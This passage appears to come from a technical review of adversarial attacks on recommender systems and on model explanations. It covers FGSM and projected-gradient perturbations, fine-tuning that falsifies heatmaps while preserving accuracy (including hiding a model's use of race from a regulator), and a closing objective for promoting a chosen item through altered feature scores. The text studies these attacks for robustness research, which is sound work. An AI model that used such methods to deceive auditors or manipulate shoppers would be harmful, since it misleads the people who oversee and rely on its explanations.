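The paper's equations limit the two attacks differently, although it presents the comparison as one at a fixed budget. The single FGSM step has an L2 norm of 0.5. Each small step in the other attack has an L2 norm of 0.125, and after every step the program clips each entry of the total perturbation to between −0.5 and 0.5. For an embedding of 64 entries, this clipping allows a norm of up to 4, because every entry could change by 0.5. Starting from zero, 25 steps in the same direction could reach a norm of 25 × 0.125 = 3.125, more than six times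 the limit for the single step. The actual norm is probably smaller because the steps will not line up exactly. Four steps would have made the comparison fair, because their norms add up to at most 0.5.

The same problem affects a second finding, that the multi-step attack matches FGSM with only a fifth of the budget. The multi-step attack used an ε of 0.1, so each step had a norm of 0.025. Twenty-five such steps can reach 0.625, more than the 0.5 allowed for FGSM, and one would expect perturbations of similar length to do roughly equal damage. The experiments show that repeated steps can erase nearly everything a model has learned about individual tastes, but as printed they do not separate the effect of recomputing the gradient from that of moving the parameters further.

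Adversarial training helped only partly. On LastFM, one FGSM step lowered the NDCG of the APR model by 11%, from 0.2421 to 0.2147. Projected gradient descent lowered it to 0.1030, averaged over runs with different numbers of steps, so the model kept 43% of its NDCG, compared with 5% for the ordinary model. APR trains against one FGSM step, so its weaker protection against attacks with more steps is unsurprising.

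The published version, *MSAP* by Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues, keeps the same limits but adds results for groups of users and items. On MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, one FGSM step halved NDCG for the least popular quarter of items, from 0.054 to 0.027, but lowered it only from 0.300 to 0.284 for the most popular. Projected gradient descent reduced NDCG to zero for the least popular items and to 0.178 for the most popular. An average over all items can therefore hide severe damage to the less popular ones.

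### A stress test, not a break-in

These experiments assume that someone can change any embedding in a recommender. Anelli and colleagues wanted to find out whether training produces parameters for which a small change causes a large loss of accuracy. Their scenario does not involve an adversary who enters the system and edits its parameters. They suggest that such a change might happen when a shop updates its model after adding new users or products. He and colleagues similarly use the damage from noise as evidence of overfitting.

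Elliot, a toolkit for evaluating recommenders, can apply one-step and multi-step perturbations each time it checks a model during training. A developer can use this option to compare two models without assuming that anyone will attack either one.

An FGSM perturbation is a poor imitation of a routine update, because training moves parameters in directions that lower the loss on the new data, whereas FGSM moves them in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If FGSM causes only a small loss, most other changes of the same size should do less harm. A large loss is harder to interpret, since ordinary updates may never move the parameters in a similar direction. The random-noise result is often a better guide to the effect of accidental changes.

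Sensitivity also depends on the data. When Anelli and colleagues removed the least active users and items from MovieLens, the remaining data was less sparse and the models became more robust. Projected gradient descent lowered NDCG by 43.8% when about 5% of the possible user–item pairs had a rating, and by 28.9% when about 14% did. Review datasets are usually far sparser than either sample, so recommenders trained on them may be more fragile. However, the link between sparsity and robustness is uncertain because removing users and items also made the datasets smaller, and models trained on smaller datasets were more robust too.

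### The price of adversarial training

APR improves accuracy but can narrow the range of recommended items. *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality* (2021) found that APR amplifies popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to favour items that are already popular.

In the multi-step experiments, the APR model also recommended less variety than the ordinary model before any attack. On LastFM, the ordinary model recommended 6,220 different items across all users' lists, and the APR model recommended 3,847. On MovieLens, the counts were 2,247 and 1,486. A shop that adopts APR for protection may therefore show shoppers fewer niche products even if nobody tampers with its parameters.

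### Flat minima and the theory behind the method

He and colleagues showed that APR improved recommendations but did not prove why. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free*, offered an explanation based on the shape of the loss surface. They first found that they could drop the unperturbed loss from APR's objective without a statistically significant change in results. What remains is the worst loss near the current parameters, which they split into two parts:

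$$\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\Theta+\Delta) = L(\Theta) + R(\Theta), \qquad R(\Theta) \approx \varepsilon\|g\|$$

The term $R$ measures sharpness, the amount by which the loss can rise within the budget. Two sets of parameters may fit the training data equally well, with one in a narrow valley of the loss surface and the other in a wide, flat one. If the loss rises by $5x^2$ at distance $x$ from the bottom of the narrow valley and by $0.5x^2$ in the wide one, a step of 0.5 adds 1.25 in the first and 0.125 in the second. Adversarial training favours the flat valley. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a general method for training neural networks, has the same objective.

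New data shifts the loss surface slightly, so parameters in a flat valley are likely to remain good. Chen and colleagues support this with an upper bound on the expected loss on new data, which is the highest training loss among nearby parameter values plus a term that grows with the size of the parameters. The bound makes APR's gains plausible, although a lower bound value does not guarantee a lower loss.

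APR also takes almost twice as long to train as ordinary BPR because it needs a second gradient calculation. Chen and colleagues' alternative, SharpCF, penalises large changes in predicted scores over the last few passes. On Amazon book data, a training pass took 128.9 seconds with SharpCF, 230.1 with APR and 127.8 with BPR. NDCG for top-10 lists was 0.0294 with SharpCF, 0.0259 with APR and 0.0223 with BPR. These results do not show whether SharpCF withstands a parameter attack as well as APR does.

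Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, proved that one pass of adversarial training can leave a simple recommender with a lower chance of error than another pass of ordinary training, when both follow the same amount of ordinary training. The recommender has one item, which every user either likes or dislikes. User embeddings scatter around one point for those who like the item and around the opposite point for those who dislike it, and the sign of the product of the user and item embeddings gives the prediction. The result holds on clean data and on data containing fake users, provided that the perturbation is small enough and the two groups of users are well separated.

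The maximum size of the perturbation depends on the length of the user's embedding, and larger perturbations within that limit improve the bounds on how much the error falls. Zhang and colleagues therefore set each user's perturbation limit according to embedding length. In their experiments on full recommenders, this raised recommendation quality by an average of 13.84% over the underlying model and cut the success of fake-user attacks by 44.92% compared with the best existing defence. These were poisoning attacks, so the 44.92% figure does not measure resistance to someone who edits the parameters directly.

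### Work since 2024

Research in 2026 still uses the same mathematics for different purposes. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Embedding Learning in Federated Recommendation* (2026) uses the minimax objective and the one-step formula to train embeddings when each user's data stays on that user's device. The goal is to improve recommendations on new data. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) applies the idea of sharpness to make fake-user attacks work across different recommenders.

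*Band Together* (2026) comes closer to the case of the phone maker who wants to promote a particular phone. It deals with recommenders that use product images and text, where an attacker might change an item's content to raise its ranking. Pixels are continuous, so the obstacle that led He and colleagues to perturb parameters is much smaller here. Because the defender does not know which item an attacker will promote, the method treats every item as a possible target. During training, it perturbs the image and text embeddings of both the chosen and the unchosen item in each comparison. This noise is untargeted even though the attack it guards against is targeted, and the attack is meant to change an item's rank, not the reason a shopper sees beside it.

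## Changing a model's explanations while keeping its accuracy, from 2019

An FGSM perturbation raises a model's loss, so it tends to damage predictions and explanations together, and a shop that monitors its recommendations would have a good chance of noticing. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) showed that someone can change a model's explanations drastically and lose very little accuracy. Its main experiments used image classifiers, but the result shows what a more careful attack on a recommender might look like.

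Heo and colleagues give the example of a company that must submit an income-prediction model to a regulator. The regulator can measure accuracy on test data, but needs explanations to find out whether the model relies on race. The researchers trained such a model on census data, and its explanations gave high importance to race and sex. They then fine-tuned it, continuing training from the existing parameters. Accuracy stayed essentially the same, but the explanations no longer showed race or sex as important. The attacker in this example owns the model and so already has access to its parameters.

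### An objective with two parts

An explanation of an image classifier's prediction is often a heatmap that scores each part of the image by its importance. Heo and colleagues attacked three methods of computing these heatmaps. SimpleGradient uses the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Grad-CAM combines gradients with the network's activity at a late layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the class score backwards through the network, layer by layer.

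The attack fine-tunes the parameters to minimise

$$L(\Theta) = L_C(\Theta) + \lambda L_F(\Theta)$$

$L_C$ is the ordinary classification loss, which keeps predictions accurate. $L_F$ is a penalty that falls as the heatmaps approach what the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the attacker will give up to reduce it. Fine-tuning minimises the total, $L_C + \lambda L_F$. With $\lambda = 2$, a step that raises the classification loss by 0.05 and lowers the penalty by 0.10 reduces the total by 0.15. The experiments used $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 15.

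The penalty includes the explanation method, so the attacker has to know which method people will use to inspect the model. The change to the model applies to every image it later processes, while an attacker who alters inputs has to work on each image separately.

### Passive and active fooling

Passive fooling makes explanations uninformative. Heo and colleagues tried three versions:

- Location fooling pushes importance toward a fixed region. They chose a frame around the edge of the image, which covers about half its area.
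- Top-k fooling lowers the scores of the pixels that the original heatmap ranked highest.
- Center-mass fooling moves the heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible from its original position.

Active fooling produces a specific false explanation. Heo and colleagues built 1,300 composite images, each containing an African elephant and a fire engine, and used 1,100 of them for fine-tuning. The penalty term trained the model to swap the two heatmaps, so that the explanation for "elephant" would highlight the fire engine and vice versa.

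These categories don't quite match untargeted and targeted attacks. Location fooling is passive, but it has a definite target, the frame. Noppel (2026) classifies top-k fooling as untargeted in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, and calls the swap "semitargeted" because the desired heatmap depends on the image.

Heo and colleagues measured the fooling success rate, the share of test images whose heatmaps pass a threshold. For center-mass fooling, the heatmap's centre has to move by at least a tenth of the image's diagonal. For active fooling, they compared the new elephant heatmap with the two original ones using rank correlation, which is 1 when two heatmaps have all locations in the same order of importance. The new heatmap's correlation with the old fire-engine heatmap has to exceed its correlation with the old elephant heatmap by at least 0.5, so correlations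 of 0.7 and 0.1 would count as a success. The team set the thresholds by looking at heatmaps from different stages of fine-tuning, so the success rate depends partly on their judgement of which heatmaps look fooled.

### Results on three image classifiers

The experiments used three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives passive success rates on 10,000 test images for the matched cases, where the test and the penalty used the same explanation method.

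| Passive fooling | Explanation method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | LRP | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| Location | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Top-k | LRP | 96.3% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Center-mass | LRP | 99.9% | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Center-mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |

The fooling success rate exceeded 50% in 17 of the 18 cases. Fooling one explanation method sometimes fooled another. However, Top-k fooling aimed at Grad-CAM on ResNet50 succeeded for 99.9% of Grad-CAM heatmaps but only 5.3% of LRP heatmaps, so someone who checked that model with both methods would have had a good chance of noticing the disagreement.

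Active fooling was harder. On VGG19, an attack on LRP swapped about 95% of the heatmaps in 200 held-out composites. On ResNet50, the success rate was 76% to 88% for Grad-CAM but only 32% to 34% for LRP. On DenseNet121, the success rate was 0% to 4%. Heo and colleagues suspected that the differences were related to model complexity, though they also thought their strict threshold excluded some partial swaps on DenseNet121.

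The paper reports that manipulation lowers top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first guess is right, by around 2 percentage points. Top-5 accuracy, which accepts any of the first five guesses, falls by around 1 point. Across all 24 manipulated models, the average losses were 1.6 points for top-1 and 0.8 for top-5, and the largest were 3.1 and 1.6.

Average accuracy can stay high even when accuracy falls in the classes that the attacker tampered with. Heo and colleagues checked for this and concluded that the losses were spread over all classes. However, in the VGG19 model with the successful LRP swap, top-5 accuracy on fire engines fell from 94% to 78%, a much larger drop than the model's overall top-5 loss of 0.6 points. The fire engine drop may be partly chance, since it represents 8 of only 50 images.

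### Whether the model's reasoning changed

A new heatmap may still be correct, because fine-tuning might have taught the model to classify images by different regions. To check, Heo and colleagues disturbed parts of each image in the heatmap's order of importance and measured how quickly the prediction deteriorated. If the heatmap is correct, disturbing its top-ranked regions should worsen the prediction most.

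They compared the original DenseNet121 with a version whose Grad-CAM heatmaps they had altered by top-k fooling. When they perturbed image regions in the order ranked by the original heatmaps, both models' predictions deteriorated almost identically. When they used the altered heatmaps' order, both models' predictions deteriorated less than with a random order. The manipulated model was therefore still using much the same regions as before, and its new heatmaps pointed to regions that mattered less than random ones. This is good evidence that the altered explanations were false, but it covers only one network and one kind of fooling.

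Heo and colleagues also looked for simple ways to expose or prevent the manipulation. Adding random noise to the parameters reduced the accuracy of a manipulated ResNet50 and the original in much the same way, so it did not reveal which model had been manipulated. Location fooling also worked on a ResNet50 that they had adversarially trained against altered images. This does not show whether training on perturbed parameters would help.

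### Why gradients are easy to change

Many models can make the same predictions on real data. Suppose two inputs, $a$ and $b$, are equal in every real example. A model that computes $2a$ and another that computes $2b$ then give identical outputs on those examples, but their gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 2). A gradient-based explanation attributes the output only to $a$ in the first model and only to $b$ in the second. An attacker can therefore replace one model with the other to change the explanation without changing any predictions on real data.

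*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) developed a general theory of this effect, showing that a manipulated model can reproduce any target explanations while keeping its class probabilities the same on all data points. Fine-tuning is less exact in practice, which is why the ImageNet models lost some accuracy.

Averaging heatmaps makes the attack harder. SmoothGrad, a variant of SimpleGradient, adds random noise to an image many times and averages the resulting heatmaps. When Heo and colleagues tried location fooling against it on VGG19, they had to give up around 10% of top-5 accuracy to make the heatmaps look convincingly fooled.

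A function of one variable shows why. Adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ changes the output by at most 0.01, but it can change the slope at a point by as much as 10. The average slope over an interval depends only on the outputs at its two ends, so over an interval of length 1 the added term changes the average by at most 0.02. To change an averaged gradient substantially, an attacker has to change the model's outputs on nearby inputs, which can easily affect how it classifies real images.

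### The opposite of loss-maximising noise

The FGSM perturbations that Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra used in 2023 raise the recommender's training loss, whereas Heo and colleagues keep the prediction loss low. The recommender attack limits how far the parameters can move, but not how badly the model then performs. Fine-tuning with $L_C + \lambda L_F$ penalizes poor performance but lets the parameters move any distance. An attacker could combine the two constraints, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, suggests limiting the weight change as one way to keep a manipulated model close to the original.

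Noise chosen to maximise a model's loss harms its predictions by design. A test that uses such noise can show that explanations are fragile, but not whether an attacker could change them unnoticed. Testing this would require an objective that rewards both good rankings and changed explanations. An attacker might use a similar objective to promote a target item.

"Keeping its accuracy" can also mean either that the manipulated model is about as accurate as the original or that it gives the same answers, a distinction Noppel draws. Two classifiers with accuracies of 76% and 75% could disagree on up to 49% of images, if they never made a mistake on the same one. Noppel considers accuracy the more sensible test in most cases, but agreement reasonable when an attacker replaces a model already in use. A manipulated recommender could likewise keep its NDCG while showing many shoppers different phones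 than the original did.

### Later attacks, 2020 to 2026

Researchers have since extended model manipulation to other kinds of data and explanations. The 2023 survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* lists attacks on models trained on credit and crime records, including one on counterfactual explanations, the type that CountER produces. In the peer-reviewed conference paper *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations*, Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) attacked methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs, so an explanation method is not safe just because it doesn't use the model's gradients.

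*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024; NeurIPS 2025) attacks feature visualisation, which generates an image that strongly activates one part of a network to show what that part detects. The attack's objective weights a preservation loss by $\alpha$ and a manipulation loss by $1-\alpha$. The preservation loss compares the network's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, which is a stricter requirement than accuracy alone.

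In one test, they fine-tuned ResNet-50 so that the visualisation for "wolf spider" would resemble a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. With $\alpha = 0.9$, accuracy barely changed, from 76.13% to 76.07%, but the manipulation failed. With $\alpha = 0.64$, the visualisation took on the dog's eyes and fur pattern, and accuracy fell to 75.13%. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.3 lowered accuracy to 52.09% without bringing the image closer to the target. An attacker therefore has to search for a good balance between accuracy and control over the visualisation, because sacrificing more accuracy does not necessarily give more control.

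Model size also affected how much accuracy was lost. When Bareeva and colleagues manipulated 16 networks trained on small photographs, the four narrowest lost between 30 and 51 points of accuracy, while the four widest lost between 2 and 5. If the same holds for other kinds of explanation, a small recommender may have too little spare capacity to stay accurate when its explanations are changed substantially.

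Some models, such as EFM, have explanations built into their structure. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested whether this protects them from manipulation. They used ProtoViT, an image classifier that compares parts of a new photograph with stored examples called prototypes and displays the matching prototypes as its explanation. They replaced the prototypes of a bird classifier with the closest matches from photographs of cars, then fine-tuned it. The accuracy of the best version fell only from 87.2% to 85.7%, although its explanations for birds now showed headlights and doors. The smallest version fell further, from 84.5% to 77.8%.

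Baniecki and Biecek argue that this substitution would not work on concept bottleneck models, which learn named concepts from labelled data. EFM is closer to that design, because training ties its feature scores to what reviewers wrote about features such as the battery or the screen. But this tie is enforced only during training, so someone who edits the parameters afterwards can still change the scores.

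None of these studies concerns recommenders, and nobody appears to have published an attack that fine-tunes one to change its feature-level explanations while preserving its rankings. The designs of existing models suggest that such an attack could work. In EFM, the feature table $V$ directly affects explanations but is not used to predict ratings. A simple change of slope should have little effect on CountER, which measures how far a phone's score falls when a feature gets substantially worse. But the worsened phones are hypothetical and never appear in a test of ranking quality. An attacker could try to change their scores without changing those of real phones, which would alter CountER's explanations without lowering NDCG.

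## The first attack test on recommender explanations, 2023

In 2023, Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra measured how easily a recommender's feature-level explanations break when someone perturbs its parameters, which the work on image classifiers does not show. Theirs appears to be the first experiment of its kind. They perturbed the parameters of EFM, A2CF and CountER, then compared the features each one displayed with those users had praised in their reviews. Such tests are still uncommon. *RobustExplain* (2026), which tests explanations written by large language models, notes that research on explainable recommendation rarely evaluates stability under realistic noise in user behaviour.

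Let $Q$ be the quality of a trained model's explanations and $Q'$ their quality after a perturbation of size ε. The hypothesis was that the loss $Q - Q'$ would grow with ε and would be larger for FGSM perturbations than for random noise. The paper's introduction describes a phone maker promoting its own phone, but the experiment used only untargeted perturbations, so it measured how much they degrade explanations, not whether an attacker can control them.

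### Data, noise and budgets

The Amazon Electronics data has 2,832 users, 19,816 items, 53,295 reviews and 105 features. The Yelp data has 12,163 users, 20,256 businesses, 510,396 reviews and 107 features. Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra kept only users with at least 10 reviews on Electronics and 20 on Yelp.

Each user's test set contained five held-out items, the last ones the user had interacted with, and 100 random items the user had not interacted with. NDCG measures how near the top the model ranks the five held-out items. A random ordering of the 105 items would score about 0.34 on average, so a model with an NDCG of 0.40 is only slightly better than chance.

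Each model recommended five items per user and displayed five features for each item. Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra could score an explanation only if the user had reviewed the recommended item. They averaged precision, recall and F1 over these cases.

The 2023 study perturbed the hidden layers of CountER's network, A2CF's embeddings and matching weights, and EFM's explicit factors $U_1$, $U_2$ and $V$. It gave EFM equal numbers of explicit and hidden factors and tested it only with random noise. Perturbation budgets went up to 2 on the Electronics dataset and 1 on Yelp.

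For random noise, they drew numbers from a normal distribution and scaled them to the budget. A footnote adds that for embeddings the limit applies to each column separately. The paper doesn't specify what a column contains, and the size of the attack depends on it. If a column holds one factor for every item, a norm of 1 is spread over 20,256 numbers on Yelp, so a typical number moves by 0.007. A column of the feature table would have only 107 numbers, and each would typically move by 0.097, about 14 times as much. If a column instead holds one item's whole embedding, every embedding can move by the full ε, as in the 2018 experiments by He and colleagues. Either way, a budget of 1 allows a different size of attack on A2CF's embeddings than on CountER's network.

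### What the noise did to the scores

The table shows the scores at the largest budgets, ε = 2 for Electronics and ε = 1 for Yelp.

| Data | Model | F1, clean | F1, random | F1, FGSM | NDCG, clean | NDCG, random | NDCG, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | CountER | 0.0593 | 0.0601 | 0.0322 | 0.4889 | 0.4878 | 0.3993 |
| Electronics | A2CF | 0.0441 | 0.0260 | 0.0087 | 0.4059 | 0.3819 | 0.3603 |
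| Electronics | EFM | 0.0900 | 0.0284 | – | 0.4319 | 0.3800 | – |
| Yelp | CountER | 0.0232 | 0.0225 | 0.0159 | 0.5365 | 0.5350 | 0.3441 |
| Yelp | A2CF | 0.0204 | 0.0202 | 0.0150 | 0.6454 | 0.6043 | 0.6361 |
| Yelp | EFM | 0.0308 | 0.0237 | – | 0.3127 | 0.2878 | – |

FGSM perturbations lowered F1 more than random noise did for both CountER and A2CF, on both datasets and at every budget. The largest fall was on Electronics, where A2CF lost 80% of its F1 and CountER lost 46%. This supports the second part of the hypothesis well.

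Random noise left CountER's F1 roughly unchanged on both datasets and A2CF's roughly unchanged on Yelp, but EFM lost 68% of its F1 on Electronics and 23% on Yelp. Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra's conclusion that all three models are vulnerable to noise is therefore too broad for random noise. An FGSM perturbation would probably have done more damage, and they applied gradient-based noise to EFM in their 2024 paper.

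A2CF's 80% loss suggests that the program used in the test recomputed the feature scores from the perturbed embeddings. If the program had stored A2CF's completed tables, as the published design allows, it would have displayed the same features for the same item after the attack.

### Rankings and explanations did not fall together

According to Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra, noise makes the model's predictions less accurate, and the model then picks the wrong features to explain its worse recommendations. The results for A2CF and EFM on Electronics fit this account, because F1 and NDCG both fell each time the random noise increased. But both scores would also fall if the noise damaged the recommendations and the explanations separately.

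A2CF on Yelp was an exception. At ε = 1, the FGSM perturbation cut the explanations' F1 by 26% but the rankings' NDCG by only 1.4%. At ε = 0.8, F1 was 24% lower than before the attack, while NDCG was slightly higher, at 0.6462. Random noise hurt the rankings more than the explanations, lowering NDCG by 6.4% and F1 by less than 1%.

This may be because A2CF's training objective includes errors in the feature scores. If those errors dominate the gradient, an FGSM step will mostly damage the scores used for the explanations. This would also explain the odd result that FGSM harmed A2CF's rankings on Yelp less than random noise did.

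CountER on Yelp is also a problem for the idea that bad recommendations caused the bad explanations, because most of the fall in F1 came at the smallest FGSM budget and most of the fall in NDCG came at larger ones. A budget of 0.2 lowered F1 by 29% and NDCG by only 4%. Raising the budget to 1 cut NDCG from 0.5155 to 0.3441, about the level of a random ordering, but lowered F1 only from 0.0164 to 0.0159.

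EFM's Yelp results are hard to trust as further evidence. Its NDCG fell from 0.3127 to 0.1400 at ε = 0.4, then rose to 0.2809 at ε = 0.6, while F1 declined gradually. Even the unperturbed score is below the 0.34 of a random ordering. In a test with 105 items, a model that put all five real choices in places 96 to 100 would score 0.26. An average of 0.14 would mean that at least nearly half of the real choices landed in the last five places, which random noise should not cause. The EFM test may have differed from the one described in the paper, or the figures may contain an error.

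The A2CF result matters most for a shop, because a team that monitored only ranking quality would see a change of about 1% and could easily miss the loss in explanation quality. However, the result comes from untargeted noise on one model and one dataset, and nobody designed the noise to preserve the rankings.

### How much there was to lose

The maximum F1 on Yelp is 1/3, so a score of 0.02 is not as low as it looks. Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra state in their 2024 paper that each Yelp review yields at most one feature. An explanation that includes this feature among its five has a precision of 1/5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 1/3.

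The published scores are consistent with this, since recall is five times precision in every Yelp row. Each explanation therefore scores either 1/3 or 0, and recall is the share of explanations that included the feature the user praised.

The FGSM perturbation at ε = 1 lowered CountER's hit rate from 6.95% to 4.76%. Five features picked at random from 107 would have a hit rate of 5/107, or 4.67%. CountER was therefore only 2.3 percentage points better than chance before the attack, and the attack removed nearly all of that advantage. A2CF fell from 6.13% to 4.50%, slightly below chance. EFM fell from 9.24% to 7.10% under random noise, which was still higher than CountER's rate before the attack.

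However, picking at random from all features is a rough baseline. CountER's mask limited it to features the user had mentioned, and random picks from those would probably be correct more than 4.67% of the time. According to the paper, the mask covers features from all of a user's reviews. If that includes the held-out reviews, the mask also reveals part of the answer.

Some features are also far more common than others. If 20% of Yelp reviews praised the food, a program that displayed "food" and any four other features for every business would have a hit rate of at least 20%, without learning anything about the user or the business.

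*Comparative Explanations via Counterfactual Reasoning in Recommendations* (Yu, 2025) shows how much such habits can contribute. On Amazon electronics reviews with 877 features, random picks had a precision of 0.001. Picking the features that the user cared about most, according to the user–feature matrix, raised precision to 0.059, compared with 0.086 for EFM and 0.081 for CountER. Because this simple rule based on the user's past reviews achieved more than two thirds of either model's precision, beating random picks is weak evidence that a recommender's explanation fits the item.

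Five features picked at random from the 105 in Electronics would have an expected recall of 5/105, or 4.76%, however many features a review praises. Clean A2CF had a recall of 10.3%. Random noise at ε = 2 lowered it to 5.9%, near chance, and FGSM lowered it to 2.0%, less than half of chance. This suggests that FGSM pushed the explanations away from the features users praise, rather than only scrambling them. That would make sense, because a perturbation that raises the error in feature scores would tend to lower scores that should be high. The result is not evidence that an attacker could choose which features appear instead.

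### Weak models to start with

The clean scores are also much lower than those in the original CountER paper, although Tan and colleagues used an Electronics dataset with the same numbers of users, items, features and reviews. In their paper, multi-feature explanations had an F1 of 0.253 for A2CF and 0.275 for EFM, compared with 0.044 and 0.090 in the 2023 test. CountER scored 0.221 in their paper even without the mask, but 0.059 with the mask in the 2023 test.

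The number of displayed features does not explain the difference. CountER's explanations in the 2021 paper contained 2.79 features on average, and the other models displayed as many. Showing five features instead should lower precision and raise recall, but A2CF's recall was 10.3% in 2023, down from 53.7% in 2021.

The choice of items may explain part of the gap. For multi-feature explanations, Tan and colleagues compared models only on items that both CountER and the other model had recommended, and these may have been easier to explain. Yu's scores are also low, with CountER reaching a recall of 0.168 on electronics, though that dataset has many more features.

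Differences like these are common in this field. In *From Top-1 to Top-K*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated eleven counterfactual explainers, which explain a recommendation in terms of the user's past interactions rather than product features. They found that earlier papers had used different datasets, recommenders, measures and explanation formats, which made their results hard to compare or reproduce.

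The share of F1 that a model loses is therefore more useful than its absolute score, but that share may depend on how good the model was at the start. A model that barely beats chance may have many nearly tied features, which small changes can easily reorder. The 2023 results do not show whether A2CF would also lose 80% of its F1 if it started at 0.25.

### Uneven curves and changing samples

The first part of the hypothesis, that damage grows with the budget, held for A2CF on Electronics but not for CountER. At FGSM budgets of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, CountER's F1 on Electronics was 0.0248, 0.0287, 0.0245 and 0.0322, respectively. F1 was 58% below the clean score at the smallest budget but only 46% below it at the largest. NDCG fell steadily over the same range.

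Some of this unevenness may be chance. The paper gives one score for each setting, without error bars or the number of explanations scored. The fall in CountER's hit rate on Yelp from 6.95% to 4.76% would be about two standard errors if 1,000 explanations were scored, which is borderline, but more than six if 10,000 were.

On Yelp, random noise moved CountER's F1 by up to 3% in either direction from its clean score, with no clear trend, so differences of this size probably mean little. The FGSM losses of 26% to 80% are much larger, and chance is unlikely to explain them all.

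The set of scored explanations can also change from one perturbation budget to the next. Suppose a model recommends two phones that a shopper later reviewed. Its explanation for Phone A names a feature the shopper praised, but its explanation for Phone B does not, so the hit rate is 50%. If a perturbation pushes Phone A out of the top five, only Phone B is scored and the hit rate falls to zero, although neither explanation has changed. If Phone B drops out instead, the hit rate rises to 100%.

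This could explain why CountER's F1 rose at the largest budget on Electronics. CountER's results can also vary because its search sometimes finds no explanation for a recommended item, and a perturbation may change how often that happens.

It also weakens the evidence from A2CF on Yelp. NDCG there measures the ranking across up to 100 positions, while the scored explanations come only from the top five, so the top five could change for many users with little effect on the average NDCG. Comparing explanations for the same user–item pairs before and after the attack would show whether the explanations themselves changed. The 2024 follow-up took a step toward this by using a fixed evaluation set.

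### Explicit and hidden factors

A2CF and EFM lost the largest share of F1 on Electronics, while CountER lost the largest share on Yelp. Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra suggest that explicit factors, which stand for named features or help to estimate their scores, make a model fragile when the dataset is small. They suspect that the many hidden factors in a neural network like CountER's are the greater weakness on large datasets.

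The results in this comparison use different budgets and types of noise. The Electronics result comes from ε = 2 and the Yelp result from ε = 1. The next table shows the loss of F1 on both datasets at ε = 1.

| Model | Electronics, FGSM | Yelp, FGSM | Electronics, random | Yelp, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountER | 52% | 32% | 2% | 3% |
| A2CF | 40% | 26% | 27% | 1% |
| EFM | – | – | 50% | 23% |

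The reversal disappears when the two datasets are compared at equal budgets. On both, CountER lost more than A2CF under FGSM, and EFM lost the most under random noise. A2CF lost more than CountER on Electronics only at ε = 1.5 and above, and Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra did not test budgets that large on Yelp. The apparent effect of dataset size could therefore be an effect of the budget.

A2CF and EFM lost a smaller share of F1 on Yelp than on Electronics, as did CountER under FGSM. But the datasets differ in more than size. The Yelp data is about twice as dense, and Anelli and colleagues found embedding-based recommenders more robust on denser data. Yelp's limit of one feature per review also changes how F1 behaves.

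The per-column limit may also contribute. If a column holds one factor for every user, the same budget covers 12,163 users on Yelp and 2,832 on Electronics, so each user's numbers move only about half as far on Yelp. CountER's network layers do not grow with the number of users, so its perturbation would not shrink this way.

A proper test of the conjecture would perturb the explicit and hidden factors separately. EFM suits this test because it has equal numbers of both but uses the hidden factors only in its predicted ratings. Perturbing $H_1$ and $H_2$ could change which items EFM recommends, but would not change any item's feature scores. To isolate the effect of dataset size, one could train the same model on random samples of different sizes from Yelp's users and attack each version with the same change per embedding.

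## How altered feature scores could promote a target item

A phone maker benefits from damaging a recommender's explanations only if shoppers then choose its phone. The 2023 paper by Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra opens with an example of how this might happen. A shopper is choosing between two phones that suit them well and a third that suits them less. The maker of the third phone adjusts that phone's battery or screen score to match the shopper's interests. The explanation then makes the phone look like a good fit and draws attention away from the better ones.

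The paper's experiment did not test this scenario, because its perturbations were untargeted and could easily have moved the maker's phone down the list. A higher battery score can move a phone up the list and change the reason shown beside it, but either effect can occur without the other.

### An objective for one chosen phone

A targeted attack has to show the target item, display a feature that the shopper values, and leave other recommendations nearly unchanged so that nobody notices. One can write each requirement as a penalty and minimise the weighted sum:

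$$\min_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; L_{\text{rank}}(\Delta) + \mu\,L_{\text{reason}}(\Delta) + \nu\,L_{\text{rest}}(\Delta)$$

$L_{\text{rank}}$ is how many points the target falls short of the position the attacker wants. $L_{\text{reason}}$ is how many points the desired feature trails the one the explainer would display. $L_{\text{rest}}$ is the average change in the scores of all other items. The constants $\mu$ and $\nu$ set the relative importance of the penalties, and the attacker averages the sum over the shoppers they want to reach.

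Attacks that promote items through fake data already use versions of $L_{\text{rank}}$. According to *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (2024), some maximise the target's predicted probability of being recommended, while others try only to raise it above other items' probabilities. The other two penalties resemble the two parts of the objective for active fooling of image classifiers.

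Some side effects are unavoidable. Even if $L_{\text{rest}}$ is zero, a phone that enters a five-phone list pushes another one out.

### Rank and reason can move separately

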